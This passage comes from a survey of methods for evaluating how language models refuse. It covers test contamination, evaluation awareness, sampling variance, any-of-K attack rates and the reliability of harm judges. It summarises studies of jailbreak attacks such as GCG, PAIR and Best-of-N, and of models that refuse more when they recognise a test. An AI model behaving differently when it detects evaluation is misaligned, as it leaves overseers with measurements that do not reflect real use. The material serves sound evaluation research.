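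| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% → 0.3% | 0.7% → 2.0% |

On HarmBench, rewriting the prompts lowered the ASR for five of the eight models and raised it by at most 0.3 points for the others. This is fairly good evidence that these models' HarmBench scores don't depend on memorised wording. But the models could have learned the style of the test, since a reworded prompt is still a short, direct request.

On WildGuardMix, rewriting raised the ASR for seven of the eight models, and two explanations fit the results. One is that some of the models may have trained on the original prompts, which come from the part of WildGuardMix published for training. The other comes from Neuwinger and colleagues, who saw a similar rise in their paraphrase results. They note that many WildGuardMix prompts surround the request with a long story or role-play, which a paraphrase can change, whereas a paraphrase of a HarmBench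 prompt mostly repeats the same request.

The evidence that test prompts can reach training data is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much this raises a chat model's refusal rate.

### Hidden and refreshed prompts

The cleanest way to test whether exposure to published prompts raises a model's refusal rate is to keep a random half of the prompts hidden from the start. For example, an evaluator could write 800 prompts by one procedure and publish only 400. The two halves then differ in difficulty only by chance, so if a later model refuses clearly more of the public half, exposure is the likely reason. With refusal rates near 90%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 4 points between halves of this size, so the test detects only fairly large effects. It also can't detect whether a model has learned the general style of the prompts, because that would raise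 its refusal rate on both halves.

MLCommons keeps the prompts for AILuminate's official test hidden and gives developers a separate practice set. Developers also have private tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to make the model misbehave. Such prompts are harder for other developers to copy, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts are harmful or whether OpenAI also trained on similar conversations.

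Hidden prompts can also lose their value if a developer acts on the results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of the biological misuse risks of OpenAI's model. An early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's "screening-evasion" benchmark, though versions with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The change may well have made the model safer, but the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would have been on a first attempt. SecureBio would need new requests that OpenAI had no chance to respond to in order to find out whether the improvement was general.

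Another approach is to replace the prompts regularly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, a capability test that draws its questions from recent sources. A test built after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifying which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

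### Models that recognise a test

Even a completely new prompt can look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers usually look for evaluation awareness by checking that reasoning for remarks about a test. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

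The remarks are common in some settings. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused in 34.7% of the replies that didn't mention a test, 42.6% of those that described the prompt as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% of those that described it as a test of its safety. Across all replies that mentioned a test, the refusal rate was about 62%.

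It would be a mistake to conclude that recognising a test raises refusal by 27 points. Replies that mention a test tend to come from different prompts than replies that don't. As an invented example, suppose a model gives 100 replies to each of two prompts:

| | Replies that mention a test | Refusal rate, with or without a mention |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prompt | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| Blatant prompt | 90 of 100 | 90% |

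Mentioning a test has no effect on whether the model refuses either prompt. But when the evaluator pools the replies to both prompts, the model refuses in 83% of those that mention a test and 27% of those that don't, a gap that comes entirely from the difference between the prompts.

When Zhuang and Aranguri weight each prompt equally, the gap between replies that mention a safety test and those that mention no test falls from 45 to 35 points, so some of the gap came from the mix of prompts. The remaining gap need not be causal, even for a single prompt. If the model's reasoning happens to focus on how suspicious a request looks, that could lead it both to mention a test and to refuse. The 55 prompts are also unrepresentative, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose those that produced the most remarks about testing.

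They also inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, then let the model continue. Different sentences changed the compliance rate by between −10.0 and +12.9 points compared with a general sentence about being tested. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of recognising a test compared with not recognising one. The paper also contradicts itself on whether sentences about abilities or about safety made the model more compliant.

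Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, changed the model's internal processing instead. They found the neurons (individual units in the model) whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and other sentences, then fixed those neurons at their average activity for the other sentences. Before the change, 12.6% to 51.8% of replies mentioned a test, depending on the model and the test. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%.

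Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, but Feng and colleagues found that the model's remarks about being tested explain little of the change. On SORRY-Bench questions for which the model mentioned no test either before or after the intervention, its refusal rate still fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when they fixed 30,000 neurons, compared with 54.5% when they fixed randomly chosen ones.

To explain the fall, they repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. They could then divide the decrease in refusals into three parts:

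- Losing the remarks about a test accounts for 4–10%, and the margin of error includes zero.
- Losing the direct push towards refusal accounts for 48–57%.
- The remaining 39–47% comes from weaker unspoken awareness or from other internal changes.

So about half of the decrease occurred because the intervention weakened refusal directly. A fall in refusals after an experiment suppresses awareness can therefore greatly overstate how much awareness matters. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, fixing only 1,000 neurons made remarks about testing much rarer but left refusals almost unchanged. However, the decomposition covers only one model and can't show how much of the last part is really due to awareness.

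The two studies provide strong evidence that models refuse more often when they remark on being tested, but weak evidence about how much awareness of a test itself raises a refusal score.

### What this means for newer models

Recent reports suggest that awareness of being tested is common in leading models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you're testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI warns in the model's system card that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove the model reliable, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Apollo's figure comes from alignment tests, however, and the rate could be quite different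 on a list of direct harmful requests. The figure also measures only how often the model noticed a test, not whether it then behaved differently.

A comparison of two models is biased if one recognises the test more often. Feng and colleagues found that how often a model does so can change during training. They compared three successive training stages of OLMo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The model mentioned testing about equally often after the first two stages, but much more often after the last, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

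If a model recognises the test in a fraction *a* of its replies, and recognition raises the probability of refusal by *d*, then recognition adds *a* × *d* to its refusal rate. In the worked example, suppose that *d* is 10 points and that the old model recognises the test in 10% of replies and the new one in 40%. Recognition then adds 1 point to the old model's score and 4 points to the new one's. Without it, their refusal rates would be 87% and 88%, and the gain would be 1 point instead of 4.

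An evaluator can estimate a by counting how often the model remarks that it is being tested, though this will miss cases where the model recognises the test without saying so. Estimating d is much harder, because it requires knowing how the model would have treated the same request in real use. One approach is to make the test look more like real use. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 by having the new model rewrite replies in real conversations.

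## Random variation between replies and the rule for counting a failure

Two runs of the same test can give different scores, even with good prompts and a model that can't tell a test from real use, because a language model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

### Why the same prompt gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T,

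probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model's first token can only be one that starts a refusal, with a probability of 90% at temperature 1, or one that starts an answer, with a probability of 10%. The odds of refusal are 9 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, so the model refuses 98.8% of the time. Raising it to 2 instead reduces the odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the model refuses 75% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the model always refuses. The random seed is a number that determines the sequence of random draws, so at any higher temperature a new seed can turn a refusal into an answer.

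Replies vary a little even at temperature 0. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different token scores, which can change which token the model picks when two have close scores. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen model answered the same harmless request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and 8 another. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors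 can also change replies, especially in models that reason at length before they answer.

But a change in wording seldom means a change in the decision to refuse. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three small models under different batch conditions. Automated labels changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts, but a human review of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones. That implies a true rate of about 0.16%, or less than one prompt in a set of 400. In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, so batching may matter more for some models.

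The system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the conversation, can have a much larger effect on the probability of refusal. This effect isn't random, but a test may use a different system prompt from the product. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a system prompt alone raised a model's refusal rate on harmful XSTest prompts from 59.0% to 78.5%, and on harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with system prompts that set eight different priorities. All 13 were more willing to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing harmful requests than when it stressed answering directly. The prompts had a much smaller effect on how well the models told harmful requests from harmless ones. The automated labels were rough (a human rater agreed with 72 of 105), but labelling errors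 alone are unlikely to have pushed all 13 models in the same direction. A refusal score therefore describes a model with a particular system prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to rerun the test.

### How often the decision changes

Under fixed settings, each prompt has some probability p that a single reply will be harmful. The one-try rate is the average of p over the prompts. Collecting one reply per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of this average but reveals little about any single prompt. For example, if p is 0.3 for a prompt, the evaluator sees only one failure or one success.

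In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much replies to the same prompt vary in four small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. It answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows how many prompts received more than one label.

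| Model | All 20 replies | Five replies at temperature 0 | Five replies at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes are minor or come from the judge. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average share of prompts with mixed labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%; if it counts as compliance, the share is 17.8%. At temperature 0, the judge gave different labels to five identical replies for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 mixed prompts. Instability also depended heavily on the topic. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. A set with many copyright requests, such as HarmBench,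 will therefore probably give less stable results than one without them.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often fewer replies give the same label as the majority of all 20. One reply agreed with the majority on 92.5% of prompts (95% interval 91.0 to 93.8), three on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. These figures combine replies at four temperatures, while most tests use only one. At temperature 0, a single reply matched the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1.0, one reply matched on 90.3% and three on 94.8%. All these percentages are somewhat too high because the replies being checked also count towards the majority. Larsen didn't repeat the calculation for the other three models, so there is no direct evidence that three replies would reach 95% for them.

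An error on 7.5% of prompts doesn't put the overall refusal rate off by 7.5 points, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the worked example, suppose the new model always refuses 320 of the 400 prompts and refuses each of the other 80 with a probability of 60%. It refuses 368 on average, but two runs would typically differ by about 5 refusals, and roughly one time in 20 by 12 or more. Chance variation between replies could thus account for a good part of the 16-refusal gain, though probably not all of it. (How much the choice of prompts adds to this uncertainty is a separate matter.)

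Taking the majority label of several replies can also hide failures. If a model gives a harmful reply to each prompt 40% of the time, its one-try failure rate is 40%, but with enough replies the majority label for every prompt will be "refusal". An evaluator who collects several replies should average their labels instead.

### One try and many tries

A person who wants harmful help can ask again. If each try has the same probability p of a harmful reply and the tries are independent, the probability that K replies are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The probability of at least one harmful reply is therefore

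1 − (1 − p)^K

Averaging this over all prompts gives the any-of-K rate. The rate can be high even when p is small. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, it is 0.98.

The one-try rate alone doesn't determine the any-of-K rate, which also depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts. Here are two invented models, each tested on ten prompts:

| | Probability of a harmful reply | One-try rate | Any-of-3 rate | Any-of-20 rate |
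|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% on one prompt, 0% on nine | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% on every prompt | 10% | 27% | 88% |

Model A's one serious weakness is limited to certain harmful requests, and repeating the others doesn't get them answered. Model B has a small chance of answering any harmful request, so a user who keeps asking can get almost anything.

The ranking of two models can also reverse when each prompt is tried ten times and any harmful answer counts as a failure. In the worked example, the old model fails on 12% of the 400 prompts and the new one on 8%, if every non-refusal counts as harmful. Suppose the old model always answers the same 48 prompts and never answers the rest. Its any-of-10 rate is still 12%. Suppose the new model has a 20% chance of answering each of 160 prompts and never answers the other 240. It still averages 32 failures per run, or 8%, but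 over ten tries it would answer about 143 prompts at least once. Its any-of-10 rate would be 36%, three times the old model's.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found large differences of this kind in real models. They sent the 313 plain StrongREJECT prompts to five models and compared one reply at temperature 0 with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0.

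| Model | Prompts with a harmful reply, one try | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe with one try per prompt but end up 10 points apart. Llama has the lower rate until about 1,000 tries and the higher rate after that. The last column probably overstates the harm, because a judge that wrongly flags even one harmless reply in 10,000 will add false successes on many prompts.

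Collecting thousands of replies per prompt is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate high any-of-K rates from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the values of p across prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters, α and β, to the number of harmful replies for each prompt. For large K, the share of prompts that have never produced a harmful reply then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). If R(n) is the rate measured with n tries, the predicted rate with N tries is

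R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n / N)^α

For example, with α = 0.4 and a rate of 70% after 100 tries, the formula predicts 88% after 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But a Beta distribution implies that every prompt will eventually get a harmful reply, so predictions far beyond the measured range will be too high if some prompts never get one.

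Angell and colleagues estimate p itself with importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the altered version. A harmful reply that is 50 times as likely in the altered version counts as one fiftieth of a reply. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies and could detect probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 replies. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

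### The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods shows how much the counting rule can matter. It reported attack success rates of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for an older one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that the new method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study had calculated the two rates differently. For the new method, the original researchers collected 392 replies to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge classified that reply as harmful, which is close to an any-of-392 rate. For the older method, they collected a single reply to each prompt.

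If every prompt had the same p, a value of only 0.6% would produce a rate of about 0.89 over 392 tries. The new method could therefore be far less effective than the older one on any single try and still get the higher score, so we can't tell from the two scores which method is better. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the high score came from repetition. For 100 of the original prompts, they drew 49 replies under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-try rate stayed at around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered p for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but the small increases added up over 49 tries.

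In another test, they sent the 160 usage-policy prompts discussed earlier to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0 and with no jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The study that introduced these prompts tested 17 jailbreak methods on them and counted a method as succeeding on a prompt if any of about 50 tries worked. The best method scored 0.88 against this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from asking many times. Many of the prompts are harmless, so the 83% doesn't measure harm.

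### Which rate to use

The one-try rate suits questions about ordinary use. Multiplying it by the number of harmful requests gives the expected number of harmful replies, provided that the test prompts represent those requests. Angell and colleagues note that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, a model that receives a million queries a day gives one harmful reply a day on average. The test should use the same temperature and system prompt as the product. For example, a score at temperature 0 doesn't estimate the one-try rate of a product that runs at temperature 1.

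The any-of-K rate is more informative for a persistent misuser, with K set to the number of tries they could realistically make. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests might choose a K of 5, but anyone who downloads an open model can try thousands of times. The any-of-K rate can overstate the danger if the person can't tell which reply is correct, such as when one accurate set of instructions is among many wrong ones. It can also understate the danger, because a real misuser may reword the request. Angell and colleagues used another language model to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each prompt. For one request, Qwen 2.5 7B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst paraphrase.

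An evaluator can report both rates from the same data by collecting n replies to each prompt and recording the number of harmful ones, h. The average of h / n over the prompts estimates the one-try rate. For any K up to n, the estimate for one prompt is

any-of-K = 1 − C(n − h, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K replies from n. With 2 harmful replies out of 20 and K = 5, this gives 45%. Putting h / n into the earlier formula as if it were the exact value of p gives 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average. If the evaluator publishes n and h for every prompt, readers can calculate the rate for any smaller number of tries and compare two models under the same rule.

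## How judges label replies and how often they are wrong

A judge has to label each reply an evaluator collects, and every kind of judge makes mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on deliberate attempts to make language models misbehave. Of these papers, 51% used a trained classifier as a judge, 46% used a prompted language model, 18% used a keyword list and 17% used people, with some papers combining these methods. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none, so the judge's built-in rule is often the only definition a reader has.

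### Keyword lists

A keyword list takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same text the same label, but it misses refusals that use other words. For example, a reply that politely steers the user towards a legal alternative may contain none of the listed phrases.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tests a list of 31 phrases from HarmBench on 200 replies from 32 models. People identified 94 of the replies as refusals. The list found 53 of these and wrongly added 4 of the other 106 replies. These counts give three common measures of a judge:

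- Judge sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, here 53 of 94 (56%).
- Judge specificity is the share of real non-refusals that the judge labels as non-refusals, here 102 of 106 (96%).
- Precision is the share of replies labelled as refusals that really are refusals, here 53 of 57 (93%).

The list would have given a refusal rate of 28.5% for this sample, when the real rate was 47%. Studies of harm judges usually measure how well the judge detects harmful replies instead of refusals, so precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags.

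A longer list can count too many replies as refusals. The list in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) also includes ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse, so a full answer that ends with a warning can count as a refusal. On 200 replies, its labels matched the majority vote of three people only 80% of the time, and it marked more replies as refusals than they did.

The position of the phrase matters too. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, all 54 replies that opened with a listed phrase were real refusals, but 4 of the 13 with a phrase further in were substantive answers. Searching only the opening would have avoided those four errors but missed nine refusals. It would also still mislabel a reply that apologises first and then complies, like the phishing email described earlier.

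A keyword list can make a change of phrasing look like a safety gain. In the worked example, suppose both models actually refuse 380 of the 400 harmful prompts, but the list matches 352 of the old model's refusals and 368 of the new one's because the new model more often writes "I can't help with that". The whole 4-point gain then comes from the wording.

### Trained classifiers

Trained classifiers label refusals, harm, or both. Those that label refusals can do so about as consistently as people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the WildGuard classifier matched the human consensus on 96.3% of replies to XSTest prompts, and a keyword list matched it on 90.0%. Both figures exclude replies the human labellers disagreed on, so they are probably too high for the full set. Pairs of human labellers agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies.

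Results for harm vary much more. Wan and colleagues attacked two older Llama models with the 520 AdvBench prompts, appending the strings of text released with that set. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies and found 48 harmful. The table compares four automated judges with those labels. The keyword list counts every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Share of flagged replies that were harmless |
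|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 78% |

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless replies, but those errors made up almost a third of everything it flagged. This happens when harmful replies are rare, because a small percentage of a large number of harmless replies can be close to the number of harmful ones.

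Some errors come from what a classifier checks for. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful replies it missed were misinformation. It also classifies the reply without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

### Prompted language models

A prompted judge needs no training, and an evaluator can change its rule by editing the instructions, but their wording is another source of variation.

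Wan and colleagues tried four published sets of instructions with GPT-4o. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters here because two judges that each flagged 4.6% of the replies at random would still agree on 91% of them. GPT-4o, given a yes-or-no question and explicit criteria for harm, scored highest of the eight judges in the study, at 0.81. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21.

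Many prompted judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff. One set of instructions asked for a score from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3% from the same judgements. The cutoff hardly mattered for another judge, which scored replies from 0 to 10 but put nearly all of them at one end or the other.

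Published error rates for these judges can understate how often they mislabel harmful or harmless replies. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a prompted judge with human labels on 270 replies. The judge missed 26 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, which the paper reports as error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%. Both percentages are shares of all 270 replies. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the replies were harmful and 75 harmless. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, more than three times the published 3.7%.

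### Panels and people

An evaluator can also combine several judges and take the majority label. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* describes a common convention of using five judges from different companies and requiring at least three to agree. Combining judges helps most when they make different mistakes.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges matched the majority of three people on 45 of 50 replies. In all five errors, the panel labelled the reply as a refusal, while the people voted two to one that it was not. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency to label too many replies as refusals. Two judges agreed on 89 of 100 replies, and a person gave the same label to 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges had labelled an answer as a refusal. The sample was deliberately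 weighted towards difficult replies, so the error rate on ordinary ones is probably lower.

Human labels are the usual standard for these comparisons, but people also disagree, mainly about replies that fall between refusal and compliance. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two people labeled 500 replies as refusals, partial refusals or compliant replies. Their agreement was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliant replies and only 49% for partial refusals. Overall agreement was as high as 95.8% mostly because 86% of the replies were plain refusals.

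People may also lack the knowledge to judge harm. Wan and colleagues note that a labeller with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Few prompt sets give readers any way to assess such problems. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* covers 13 sets of requests for malicious code, none of which came with a standard measure of how well labellers agreed on what counts as a refusal.

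### An audit with accuracy near chance

The most pessimistic evidence about automated judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by Leo Schwinn and colleagues. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Google's Gemma. They used five types of attack:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request, with repeated tries.
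- GCG appends a string of text to the request, as in the AdvBench study.
- GCG-REINFORCE also appends a string, but uses a judge's scores to search for it.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

People labelled 6,642 of the replies on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired others for the remaining 4,272. A check of 90 hired labels found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful if the model was trying to comply. By this standard, 1,437 of the replies (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were not. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

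Schwinn and colleagues then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). On replies to direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma.

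A different cutoff wouldn't have fixed this. The researchers calculated how often JailJudge would score a randomly chosen harmful reply from Llama above a randomly chosen harmless one. The result was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, while guessing would give 50%.

### What the selection of replies does

To save labelling costs, Schwinn and colleagues first ran another judge, the classifier from StrongREJECT, on all the replies, and people then labelled only those it marked as harmful. These figures therefore don't mean that the judges are close to guessing on ordinary replies.

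The StrongREJECT classifier had low precision in the audit, because people found that almost four in five of the replies it flagged were harmless. That share depends on how many replies each attack contributed, so it isn't a general error rate. The audit doesn't show how many harmful replies the classifier missed, because nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag.

The selection also makes the test unusually hard for the other four judges. The StrongREJECT classifier had wrongly marked every harmless reply in the sample as harmful, and easy cases, such as plain refusals, were mostly gone. A judge that always agreed with the classifier would mark all 2,746 replies in the balanced subset as harmful and score 50%, even if it were right about nearly every ordinary reply. Judges that share some of the classifier's weaknesses will likewise score closer to 50% than they would on ordinary replies.

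Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, and 900 are plain refusals that any judge labels correctly. A first judge flags the other 100, half of them wrongly. If a second judge labels 55 of those 100 correctly, its accuracy is 55% on the flagged replies but 95.5% on all 1,000.

Despite the high overall figure, the attack success rate could still be wrong, because it depends on the 100 difficult replies. If the second judge finds 35 of the 50 harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 of the 50 harmless ones, the measured rate is 6.5% instead of 5%, and nearly half of the counted successes are false.

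### False alarms over many tries

False alarms distort the score most when an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of K replies. The jailbreak comparison discussed earlier used 392 tries per prompt. With that many tries, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies at random would count the attack as successful on about 98% of prompts, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. Real false alarms tend to cluster on certain prompts, which would lower this figure, but it could still be large.

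Schwinn and colleagues found that judge errors could change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate but the lowest after they adjusted for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each prompt instead of stopping at the first, because one flag was weak evidence that the attack had worked.

Using more judges doesn't necessarily prevent wrong labels. On several of the 100 requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. When three of them mislabelled a reply, the fourth usually did too, and the least accurate judge was right only 17% of the time in such cases. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, at least on replies as difficult as these.

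### Better results on other replies

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) reports very different results. Gao tested the HarmBench classifier and three small prompted models on 596 replies from the set that HarmBench's developers used to check the classifier. Three people had labelled each reply. The published figures imply that about 270 of the replies (45%) were harmful, which makes it possible to estimate the attack success rate each judge would have reported.

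| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier found nearly all the harmful replies but somewhat overestimated their rate. The prompted models missed between a third and almost all of the harmful replies, so the same replies could have produced a rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge.

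Gao's poor results for prompted judges probably don't extend to larger models. Gao used compressed models with at most 7 billion parameters, gave them one short, untuned prompt, and showed them only the first 512 tokens of each reply. GPT-4o, with a better prompt, was the best judge in the study by Wan and colleagues.

The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's study but close to chance in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. The main reason is probably how the replies were selected, since Gao's sample includes ordinary refusals and other easy cases. The classifier also had an advantage on its developers' own validation set. The audit used newer models and some newer attacks, and different people judged harm by a different rule.

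Two other studies, one by Wan and colleagues and one by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), tested the same classifier without first filtering the replies through a judge. The second, *Know Thy Judge*, used 100 replies, half of them harmful, from a public collection for comparing judges.

| Study of the HarmBench classifier | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 3% | 16% |
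| Eiras and colleagues | 12% | 22% |
| Wan and colleagues | 44% | 0.6% |

The false alarm rate in the last row is low because most of those replies were plain refusals. The high miss rate comes largely from requests for fake news and fake reviews, where the classifier and the human labeller seem to have applied different standards. One Llama reply to such a request was an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The HarmBench classifier labelled it harmless, while Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence. A judge's error rates depend on the replies and on the definition of harm, so an evaluator can't assume that rates from another study will apply.

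### The style of a reply

The style of a reply can change a judge's error rate. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same 100 replies as bullet points, news and stories. A person who labelled the new versions gave at least 99% of them the original label, which suggests the rewriting barely changed how harmful they were.

The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original style and 36% when they read like stories. The miss rate of ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful stories than originals but flagged more harmless stories. Every judge was more accurate on replies with bullet points, but only by one or two replies in 100. The sample had 50 harmful replies, so the size of all these changes is uncertain, but the HarmBench classifier's 12 additional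 misses are too many to dismiss.

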